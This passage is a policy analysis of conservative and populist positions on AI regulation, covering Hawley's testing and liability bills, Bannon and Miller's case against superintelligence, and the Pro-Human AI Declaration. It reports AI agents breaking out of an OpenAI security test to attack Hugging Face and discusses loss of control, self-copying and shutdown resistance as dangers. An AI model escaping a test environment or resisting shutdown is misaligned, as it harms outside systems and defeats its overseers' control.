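S. 2938 has no clause on bias, misinformation or lawful opinion, and it gives officials no power to order changes to a model. The phrase about "civil liberties" is the obvious one to apply to speech, but read literally it covers only an incident that damages civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once.

Testing for "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model break its own rules, is a likelier route. Many of the rules that jailbreaks target concern offensive or political content, so a government tester could end up measuring how well a chatbot follows its maker's speech rules. Although the maker would still write those rules, conservatives who remember the White House's calls to Facebook could object that officials who hold a company's weights and training data can pressure it without formal powers, and that the public might never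 find out because the tests are classified. Adding a sentence that bars the programme from evaluating lawful viewpoints would address much of this. Hawley and Blumenthal didn't include one, perhaps because they saw nothing in the bill that required it.

Hawley has shown concern about censorship. In 2019 he introduced the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act, which would have stripped the largest platforms of their legal protection under Section 230. To get it back, a platform would have had to convince a supermajority of the Federal Trade Commission, every two years, that its moderation was politically neutral. The bill was a bold attempt to regulate online speech, much closer to Blackburn's audits for political bias than to S. 2938. In 2023 he and Blumenthal proposed denying companies Section 230 protection in lawsuits over generative AI.

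Hawley's chatbot bill for minors, the GUARD Act, would also regulate what AI systems say. His office announced it in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), a month after S. 2938. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose AI solicits or produces sexual content with minors. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that companies would also have to verify users' ages and would face criminal penalties if their chatbots encouraged children to harm themselves. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves attended the launch.

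Hawley kept his views on speech but put them in separate bills from testing, so a legislator who disliked age checks could vote against them and still vote for S. 2938. Blackburn's package combines the two, so legislators can't vote on them separately.

### Workers and "creatures"

In September 2025, a few weeks before he introduced S. 2938, Hawley explained his dislike of the AI industry in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He attacked transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. He said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", because America is founded on the worth of the common man, which transhumanists reject. He also said that people are "creatures—not gods", and that their limits make them good and keep them free.

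The rest was about more everyday concerns. Hawley warned of "millions of Americans out of work" and cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He attacked Meta for approving "sensual" chatbot conversations with children, and said that protecting children should be the "lodestar" for guardrails. The excerpts in *ICYMI* (2025), released by Senator Hawley's office, don't mention weapons, infrastructure or machines that escape human control.

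Still, the speech helps explain S. 2938. Hawley said that Americans rule themselves and "allow no man or class of men to rule over us". He meant technology executives, but someone who believes this would probably think a machine nobody can switch off was worse. His concern for workers also appears in the bill, which lists unhealthy labour markets alongside attacks on the power grid.

His other AI bills follow the populist agenda more closely. Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the same week as S. 2938. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems cause, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The table compares both bills with two he sponsored in 2026.

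| Bill | Democratic partner | What it would do | Catastrophic risk? | Limits what AI systems say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, July 2025 | Blumenthal | Lets people sue over the use of their work and data to train AI | No | No |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Blumenthal | Federal testing of the most powerful systems | Yes | No |
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Dick Durbin | Product liability for AI | Partly | Indirectly, through lawsuits |
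| GUARD Act, October 2025 | Blumenthal and others | No AI companions for minors; age checks | No | Yes |
| GRID Act, February 2026 | Blumenthal | Data centres must bring their own power | No | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, autumn 2026 | Chris Murphy | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Partly | No |

S. 2938 is the only one of the six bills that is mainly about catastrophic risk. So a voter who followed Hawley in 2025 would have thought his main concern was protecting children and workers, with dangerous AI secondary, but that changed in 2026.

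### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 9 September Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI to open an investigation. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he cited "new, disturbing evidence". According to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a wide array of documents. He called the company "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue, and complained that its public report redacted important details.

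Hawley's letter told Altman that the inquiry would look beyond the hack and also examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". He cited three Anthropic researchers who had just said publicly that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all human beings within a decade. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, quotes him asking, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively, published a detailed report and was strengthening its security. Hawley was now justifying a Senate investigation partly by a kind of danger that none of the leading conservative statements against the moratorium had mentioned a year earlier.

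The break-in closely fits S. 2938's definition of loss of control, but the bill might not have prevented it. The agents were taking a test inside OpenAI, so the company had not "deployed" them in the bill's sense, and the ban would not have applied. If the model was large enough, the Energy Department could have demanded it and perhaps discovered earlier that it was prone to attacking outside systems, but the department could not have stopped OpenAI's own tests.

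Within a week, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote. They said the "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such agents could wreak havoc (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Hawley presented the proposal to reporters as an almost administrative change. He said the Trump administration was already doing some testing informally, which was good, and he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). This was a sensible pitch to a party whose president had just dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, because it let Republicans vote for testing without admitting he was wrong.

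On 30 September Hawley held a hearing on "rogue AI". Three of the five witnesses came from groups that study the loss of human control: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. Altman declined an invitation, which OpenAI said it had received only the Friday before. The other Republicans were less enthusiastic than their chairman, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Joni Ernst of Iowa admitted to fears about AI but did not want to "fall behind China". Ashley Moody of Florida came closest to Hawley's position, asking about fraud, children and incident reporting.

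Hawley used the hearing to promote a new bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to take reasonable precautions, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had told the senators that existing law might not be enough because hacking statutes often require proof of intent, a standard written for human criminals.

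"At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of AI agents. His liability bill connects catastrophic risk with the older populist idea that a company that makes a dangerous product should pay for the damage, whether the product is a chatbot that talks to a teenager about suicide or an agent that shuts down a hospital. This is a good argument when a company can pay for the damage, but not when the damage is catastrophic.

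### Data centres

In the week after the Republicans' midterm losses, Hawley posted a list of what Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. It included a "MORATORIUM on data centers", along with defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the petrol tax. According to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026), he was the first Republican senator to call for one. Data centres house the computers that train and run AI, so a national ban on new ones would slow the industry far more than S. 2938 would.

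Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in March to pause construction while Congress wrote rules for AI. Hawley gave a different reason for a pause. His spokesperson told the *Washington Examiner*, in an article that VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reproduces, that the pause would last until Congress guaranteed "no rate increases". Congress could meet this condition on electricity bills without regulating any AI models.

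Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) traces the proposal to his earlier GRID Act, which would make data centres use their own power sources and disclose how much electricity and water they use. In September he had also introduced a bill to end special tax breaks for data centres in low-income communities. His short message to colleagues, with six weeks of Republican control left, asked for cheaper electricity but did not list S. 2938, although he had demanded a vote on that bill only two months before.

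### Four objections

The strongest complaint about the burden of S. 2938 came from a specialist in another field. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) conceded that the bill gives the Energy Department no regulatory power, but called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". That prediction is too strong, because Congress would have to pass another law before anyone needed a licence. But the bill does order the department to design a licensing system, and after a year of testing models, the department would have good reason to ask for more authority.

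According to the same review, the bill provides no new money. The department would have 90 days to build a programme, using its existing budget, that could attack frontier models as skilfully as a serious criminal or spy. It might also hold copies of several companies' weights, which foreign governments would want to steal, but the bill has no rules for protecting them beyond making the tests classified. The bill could also cover a start-up that substantially modified a large open-source model.

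Republicans objected to the bill mainly because of competition with China. When Hawley and Blumenthal announced it, the White House was already warning that regulation could hurt innovation and competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Speaker Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could "self-police" and that a halt to development would make the United States lose its edge. S. 2938 does not impose a halt, so his argument does not apply to it. A developer that cooperates can release its model on schedule, unless the department interprets "participate" as a requirement to wait. The bill also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the United States, although it would be difficult to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory that gives its model away online. In the remarks Roll Call reported, Scott and Ernst did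 not explain how testing would slow anyone down. They may have expected a small rule to lead to larger ones.

Critics can also ask why the Energy Department should test AI. According to Roll Call, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat with her own frontier bill, wants the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public view, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Commerce already has CAISI, so a second programme would duplicate some of its work. The case for the Energy Department is that it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and has long experience with secrets and supercomputers. It also played no part in the disputes over online speech, which should matter to conservatives who remember how CISA's work expanded from protecting infrastructure to countering misinformation. Trahan has a point about secrecy, though, because if an official misused the programme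 to police opinions, classification would help to hide it.

Ambition may explain part of Hawley's campaign, since fighting technology billionaires could win a senator a national following. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) repeats Politico's description of a "populist push" that was exposing a split between Hawley and Trump. The November list is stronger evidence of ambition, because it came straight after an election and consisted of popular proposals. But ambition is probably not the full explanation, because Hawley proposed licensing in 2023 and testing in 2025, well before rogue agents were in the news, and neither proposal brought him obvious support in his party. His motives matter less for the quality of the bill than for how long he will keep pushing it if electricity prices turn out to be the more popular cause.

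### No Republican cosponsors

S. 2938 has admirers among people who worry about catastrophic risk. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, called the bill "an exciting step" with "a handful of small issues." It has much less support among Republican senators. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a page by the American Institute of Physics, which follows science bills, lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans. Coverage of the demand for a vote in September 2026 still attributed the bill to Hawley and Blumenthal. By contrast, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, cosponsored the GUARD Act from the start.

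S. 2938 suggests that keeping speech out of a safety bill is not enough to win over the right. The bill contains almost no speech policy, and Hawley, its Republican sponsor, has long fought Big Tech over censorship. In Roll Call's account of the September hearing, Republicans talked about China, and none called his plans censorship. The GUARD Act does restrict what chatbots may say to minors, yet it drew a Republican cosponsor because it protects children. Leaving speech out of S. 2938 seems to have spared Hawley a fight over that issue but won him no votes.

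The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* records no later action. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, chairs the committee. In September 2026 he was working on a separate AI bill with John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Even if Cruz had let S. 2938 out of committee, it would probably have needed 60 votes on the floor.

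By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills in Congress, and Hawley's S. 2938 was not among them. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, a power that S. 2938 only asks officials to study. Their sponsors included one Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. If Congress does not pass S. 2938 by early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and Hawley would have to reintroduce it in a Senate run by Democrats.

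## Steve Bannon and the religious and nationalist case against superintelligence

Steve Bannon wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, which goes further than Josh Hawley, who wants the government to test the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 Bannon signed a call for a ban alongside several Nobel laureates, and in September 2026 he and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the same event against the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, organised both the call and the event. Bannon came to his position through religion, nationalism and a dislike of billionaires, unlike most safety researchers.

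Bannon's hostility predates the moratorium. While Joe Biden was still president, he told an audience that technologists were paying for a "human 2.0" and wanted to live forever, according to a transcript by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. He applied the "Great Replacement", the far-right theory that elites are replacing native populations with immigrants, to *homo sapiens*. On *War Room* in June 2025 he called AI's leaders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". According to Salon, he said that they were after eternal life, money and power, and that "it must be stopped".

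Joe Allen of *War Room*, who wrote a book on transhumanism, told Salon that he didn't take the horsemen literally. But when Bannon called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, Allen thought Bannon meant it more literally than Allen would. Bannon also had a worldlier motive, because he was competing with Musk for influence over Trump. He had urged the president to nationalise Musk's rocket company.

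### Miller's talk to the national conservatives

The populist right argued about AI at length in early September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, where Hawley gave his speech on transhumanism. About 1,200 people registered, many of them staff in the Trump administration. Rachel Bovard also attacked transhumanism, and Mike Benz, a campaigner against online censorship, spoke about AI censorship. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, made the most systematic case against superintelligence. He posted his text on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

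Miller calls himself a conservative and a patriot, but he also worked on neural networks as a graduate student and puts the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity at well over 50%. He began with that danger, making an argument familiar to AI safety researchers. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. The result is a network with over a trillion connections, which nobody knows how to read, so they can't be sure what it will do. Miller compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, with experts disagreeing only about whether the revolver holds one round or five, which would put the chance of extinction between 17% and 83%.

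He overstated the agreement. The economist Daron Acemoglu had told Salon that many of the industry's warnings were effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies to raise money. (Acemoglu signed the call for a ban anyway.)

Miller thinks human extinction is more likely than not, but he had decided that it was among the least persuasive arguments he could give this audience, and he moved on. People "seem weirdly unconcerned" about extinction, he said, because they find it speculative or distant. He spent the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived and the industry got everything it hoped for. In his view, superintelligence would still ruin education, work, marriage and religion.

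### Four arguments and their premises

The religious argument starts from the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his image, so their worth doesn't depend on being clever or useful. It also claims that the people building superintelligence intend to make something that surpasses humanity, and that some of them hope to escape death with its help. Miller said that they were summoning a "sand-god", sand being the raw material of silicon chips, to replace the faith they had lost. If it is wrong to make a successor to what God made, or to worship a machine, then nobody should build superintelligence, however well it behaves.

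The first premise weakens the conclusion, because if human worth doesn't rest on intelligence, a more intelligent machine can't take it away. A believer could answer that people may still treat each other as worthless once machines do everything better, and that idolatry is a sin whatever the idol can do. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how people would behave, and a narrower law might deal with some of that behavior, for example by denying machines legal personhood. The premise about motives is also true of only some developers, since an engineer who wants to cure cancer may have no interest in living forever.

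Bannon's political argument is that a decision large enough to change everybody's life requires the public's consent, and that a few companies are making one without asking. He told the conference that he didn't want people in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to the United States he doubted, "making decisions for the American people". The left makes the same argument in nearly the same words. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's complaint about leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

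An argument from consent supports a ban only until the public agrees to lift it. It also applies to officials as well as companies. If a federal office and three companies decided in private which models to release, they would be deciding for everyone else, as the companies do now. Jon Askonas had feared such an arrangement, so a populist who argues from consent has reason to be careful about what kind of regulator he asks for.

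In his argument about work, Miller assumed that superintelligence would succeed. He reasoned that it could do any existing job and learn any new one faster than a person could retrain for it. Growth from AI would create billions of jobs, but other machines would do them. Families would live on government payments funded by AI companies. He estimated that these would cost $20 trillion a year, or about $59,000 per American and roughly two-thirds of US GDP. Miller doubted that the companies would keep paying for generations. Even if they did, he thought husbands would stop being breadwinners and every child would become "a ward of the state".

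Economists usually reply that earlier machines destroyed jobs and created others. Miller is right that this history is a poor guide to a machine that can do everything, including the new jobs. But people could still find work even if machines were better at everything. As long as computing power is scarce, businesses will profit by using it where it earns most and hiring people for the rest, and some customers will want a human nurse or priest whatever the machines can do. Those jobs might not pay enough to support a family, so Miller's argument is strong as a warning about wages but weaker as a prediction that everyone will be permanently unemployed.

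Bannon called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and warned that Trump's promise to spend billions on it would "crush the working class", according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. He made both complaints in the same broadcast, and *War Room* spent a great deal of time on the threat to workers. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described many episodes attacking AI companies over copyright theft and lost jobs.

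Nationalists argue that superintelligence threatens national sovereignty. In their view, a nation governs itself only if its people have the final say over what happens within its borders, and they lose that say if the country can't control its most powerful technology. Miller compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, would take American jobs and could multiply from a few to billions. He accused the Trump administration of guarding the country's physical borders while leaving its "digital borders" open.

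That argument has two versions. In the first, the machine escapes human control, which is the danger safety researchers mean. In the second, the machine stays fully under its owners' control, but the owners are either the Chinese government or a company with no loyalty to the country. The table lists the two versions separately, along with Miller's argument about extinction.

| Argument | Does it need mass death or loss of human control? | What could answer it |
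|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Yes | Good evidence that people can control the system |
| God's image | No | Nothing technical |
| Consent of the governed | No, though danger strengthens it | A public decision to go ahead |
| Work and the family | No; it assumes the machines do as they are told | Jobs or income that don't depend on the state or the companies |
| Sovereignty, against machines | Yes | A reliable way to shut the system down |
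| Sovereignty, against companies and rivals | No | National control over companies and chips |

Most of the populist case would therefore still hold if researchers solved the problem of control. That makes it more robust than a case built on a forecast, since a conservative can support a ban without believing that machines will kill anyone. But other policies could also satisfy that conservative. Someone worried about breadwinners might settle for a tax on automation, and someone worried about China might settle for tighter export controls. Neither policy would make a frontier model less likely to help someone develop a pathogen.

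In January 2026, White House correspondent Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell told Bannon on *War Room* that three other coalitions on the right were competing with the tech right for Trump's attention (Perrotta 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The populists worried about jobs, the national-security conservatives about China, and the pro-family groups about suicides and deepfake pornography. Mitchell named no coalition whose main worry was losing control of AI.

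### An argument about speech

Miller's case against superintelligence in education is partly a complaint about bias. He first discussed cheating, which had led him to return to pen-and-paper exams, and then the industry's promise of a superintelligent tutor for every child. He asked whether companies would train the tutors to encourage national conservatism, family values and the Christian faith, or "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values", and said his audience knew the answer. He said the tutors would give the industry "total educational and ideological control over future generations".

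Google's Gemini pictures had aroused the same grievance on a smaller scale. That grievance had turned Republican leaders in Washington against AI safety, but Miller used it to argue for shutting down superintelligence. The two positions are compatible because the Republican leaders blamed the people who restrain AI, while Miller blamed the people who build it. The weakness in Miller's version is that a company could have met this objection by training its tutor on conservative lines, or by letting parents choose, without making the machine any safer.

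Miller's argument about marriage is less political. He feared that young people who got used to an AI partner that was always charming and never busy would lose interest in human ones. He disclosed that he advised a company that used AI for matchmaking, and said he had no objection to a narrow system that brought men and women together, but he opposed general systems that could take a spouse's place. The later joint documents draw a similar line between useful tools and machines that replace people.

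### Sankar, China and the race

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, took the other side in a speech at the conference, arguing that the founders of technology companies were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. During audience questions, Miller told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism" and that it was planning for mass unemployment and "UBI-based communism". (UBI, or universal basic income, is a regular state payment to everyone.) The Verge, which reported the exchange, found nobody who seemed to agree with Sankar by the end of the conference.

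Bannon won applause there for calling AI a "bottomless pit" with a downside that nobody understood. The Daily Beast's *Steve Bannon Humiliated by Near-Empty Room for Weird Civil War Speech* describes a handful of listeners in an enormous auditorium at what was probably the same appearance.

Nationalists should have taken Sankar's comparison more seriously. American power has long depended on American companies, and a patriot might well want the people who build the most important technology of the century to be on his side. A year later Trump put the argument most bluntly when he said, "whoever wins AI, wins." If he was right, sovereignty is a reason to move fast, because a country that stopped while China carried on would lose control of its future to Beijing.

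Michael Toscano, who runs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said that a country willing to give up everything to beat China, including its children's happiness, was offering those children "a barren life". Miller argued that neither country could win, because they were racing off a cliff rather than up a mountain. He said that once both governments saw this, they could "easily coordinate" on stopping, and neither would be tempted to cheat.

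How far that is right depends on the chance of losing control of the machine. Suppose that building superintelligence alone is worth 10 to a government, falling behind a rival is worth −10, and losing control is worth −100 to everybody. Assume also that if both build, neither gains an advantage and the danger is the same as if only one did. If the chance of losing control is 5%, a government whose rival has stopped still gains by building (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5). At 20% it loses by building (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12), so it stops too, as Miller predicted. Building becomes a loss when the chance exceeds about 9%.

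Now suppose the danger is 20% but the rival has *not* stopped. A government can expect −20 if it builds and −28 if it holds back, because it faces the same danger either way but also falls behind if it holds back. So it builds. Each side will stop only if it is confident that the other has stopped, which requires inspections or some other way of checking. Both must also believe that the danger is high, and Trump didn't. Miller's answer to the China objection therefore depends heavily on catastrophic risk, which he had set aside because his listeners found it hard to believe.

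### The quarrel on LessWrong

Miller ended his talk by calling for a worldwide shutdown of all superintelligence development through regulation, treaty and shame. He said superintelligence was evil and that people who tried to build it should be shunned as traitors to the country and to humanity. In his view, it had become a god to millions of people, including "Rationalists". LessWrong is the rationalists' main forum, and its members include many of the people who first worked out why superintelligence might be dangerous.

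Excerpts from The Verge's report reached LessWrong before the full talk did and started a controversy, in which Miller debated Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. When Miller posted the text of his talk on 11 September, Kaj Sotala, another long-standing member, objected to it. Sotala had expected to like the post because he thought it was a good idea to appeal to conservatives through their own values, but he found it "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself". He expected anyone Miller persuaded to discount the opinions of the people who had put the most work into understanding the problem.

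Miller replied that laws and treaties would not be enough. He called moral stigma "the main lever of social power that we have", so he intended to use it against everyone associated with building such systems. He believed technical safety research would not slow the companies down, and that much of it served to make them look responsible while they pressed ahead. He thought the rationalists were naive and that "bad actors in the AI industry" were manipulating them.

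The disagreement is partly about strategy. If safety research mainly shields the companies from criticism, then courting the researchers gains nothing and shaming them may help. But Sotala had also found a flaw in the talk that doesn't depend on strategy. Miller cited the opinions of AI researchers and safety experts to show that extinction was a serious possibility, then told the same audience that the culture many of those experts came from was a godless cult. Listeners who believed that would have less reason to trust the experts about extinction.

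Miller's approach has since worked better than Sotala expected, at least among activists. Miller reported good questions after the talk and interest from conservative media, including an interview with Joe Allen, who had also recently interviewed Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Six months later, Allen and the institute's Malo Bourgon both endorsed a declaration on AI. So harsh words about Silicon Valley's atheists didn't stop the populist right from working with safety researchers. It is harder to tell whether ordinary conservatives came to trust the researchers' evidence.

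### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes it in full. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead.

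The first condition comes from concern about catastrophic risk and the second from the argument about consent, so a conservative who cared only about consent or a scientist who cared only about control could sign in good conscience. But the text leaves out nearly everything a legislator would need to know, such as how to recognise a system on the way to superintelligence, who would enforce the ban and what to do about China. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it wasn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

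The statement's best-known signers on the right were Bannon and Glenn Beck, the broadcaster who founded Blaze Media. Two evangelical leaders also signed, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals. Moore wanted powerful tools to cure diseases, but called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network had lobbied against the moratorium, wrote that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". Both men combined the religious objection with the safety researchers' objection. By the time of a later newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, almost 65,000 people had signed, including seven former members of Congress from both parties.

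The Statement doesn't mention speech. The press release includes "loss of freedoms and civil liberties" in a list of dangers ranging from unemployment to extinction, but it proposes no rule about what AI systems may say. The Statement's text thus keeps catastrophic risk separate from speech policy, which was easier because it doesn't call for giving any official a particular power.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

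The institute next wanted something broader and more detailed. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. Conservative academics and church leaders sat beside trade unionists, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Toscano had suggested at the September conference that the right should draw on unions' experience with new technology. His institute and the AFL-CIO's technology arm were now backing the same text.

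That text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March. It has 33 principles, and about a quarter of them deal with loss of control or catastrophic harm. The signers repeat the Statement's ban on superintelligence with the same two conditions. They also want:

- an off-switch in every powerful system
- no systems built so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction
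- independent review of highly autonomous systems *before* anyone develops them, by a body with authority to prohibit them
- criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm

The third demand is stricter than pre-release approval, in which the government clears a finished model, and far stricter than anything in Hawley's testing bill. But signers say only that they agree with "the spirit" of the principles, so Bannon's signature doesn't commit him to any one of them.

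The other principles cover children, jobs, monopolies, privacy and family life. Several respond directly to the populist arguments. The signers reject legal personhood for AI, want decisions about its role in work to have democratic support, and say that it should not supplant family, friendship or "faith communities". In the preamble, they warn of an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. Toscano went further in the announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), accusing both Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

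Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim signed again, according to the list of endorsers published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). The list adds Joe Allen, for a group called Humans First, and Ryan T. Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank. It also includes Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI had advertised against the moratorium, and Kelly Monroe Kullberg of the American Association of Evangelicals. These are broadcasters, pastors and heads of advocacy groups who have audiences but don't vote in Congress. On the left, the endorsers include Ralph Nader and Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union leader whom Ted Cruz had named as an enemy of the moratorium.

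The Declaration is less consistent on speech than the Statement. Its "Liberty" principle says AI must not curtail freedom of speech, religious practice or association, but other principles would regulate what AI systems say. Companies would have to label AI output that people could mistake for human work, and chatbots could not claim to be human or to have experiences they lack. Chatbots would also have to be tested before release, "like drugs", for their effect on suicidal thoughts, mental illness "and other known harms".

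Few conservatives would call a label or a suicide test censorship. But the liberty principle restrains AI, while the complaint about 2021 was that officials had pressured companies. The principle would not stop a regulator from counting misinformation among the "other known harms". Because the document is a list of aims and not a bill, a limit on regulators may have seemed unnecessary. A law based on it would need one to satisfy the conservatives who distrust that kind of discretion.

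### Bannon and Sanders in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly at a Washington hotel to press Congress to move faster. Several hundred people came, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that they included clergy of various denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, also spoke.

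The assembly issued no joint demand that could be compared with the two documents. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, drew vigorous applause for proposing to ban "AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control". Sanders and Casar were about to introduce a bill against superintelligence. Sanders also asked Trump to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the following week as planned and negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders's main example of harm was the loss of tens of millions of jobs.

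Bannon followed him on stage and agreed about the "oligarchs", saying Americans would no longer be "supplicants" to them. He disagreed completely about China. He wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). That meant no chips, legal or smuggled, and no American technology. In Curi's and Stan's reports, neither man's speech dealt with censorship or political bias.

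The difference over China matters because a treaty could slow both countries, but only if each could check on the other, while a quarantine alone would slow only China. A quarantine would not require the two countries to trust each other, and if it worked, it might give the United States enough of a lead to pause. But it would leave American companies free to build what Bannon says nobody should build. He put the quarantine first, and an administration that liked that half of his programme could adopt it and never carry out the second.

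Bannon also thought Congress was too slow to pass a law. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. Six months earlier he had endorsed a declaration that called for democratic support for decisions about AI and rejected "unilateral corporate or government decree". He could argue that executive action meets that standard because voters elected the president. But a president can revoke an executive order at any time, and two days before the assembly Trump had blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces".

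## Later attempts to override state laws, and the Republican states that resisted

In December 2025, after Congress had declined for the second time that year to override state AI laws, Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge those laws in court. Steve Bannon later told the Pro-Human Assembly that limits on AI would have to come from executive action, the same power Trump had used against state limits. The coalition that defeated the moratorium in July 2025 kept winning in Congress, but it did much worse against a president who could act without congressional votes, and it lost in two Republican-controlled states.

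### The defence bill

Ted Cruz tried again to override state AI laws within ten weeks of the 99–1 vote. In September 2025 he presented a plan with five "pillars", and Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported that one of them was to "prevent burdensome state AI regulations". But he had no must-pass bill to attach it to. By mid-November House Republican leaders were considering using the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. Alvarez (2025) dates the first reports to 17 November. Trump backed the idea the next day, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

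For supporters of the ban, the defence bill had two advantages over the budget bill. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, so the drafters could simply override state laws without disguising the ban as a condition on broadband money. Party leaders also settle the final text in private and usually bring it to the floor with no chance to amend it. Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell had defeated the ban in July by offering an amendment, and this time they might not have had the opportunity. But the defence bill could be filibustered, so even with all 53 Republicans, supporters needed seven Democratic senators, and several Republicans had already rebelled once.

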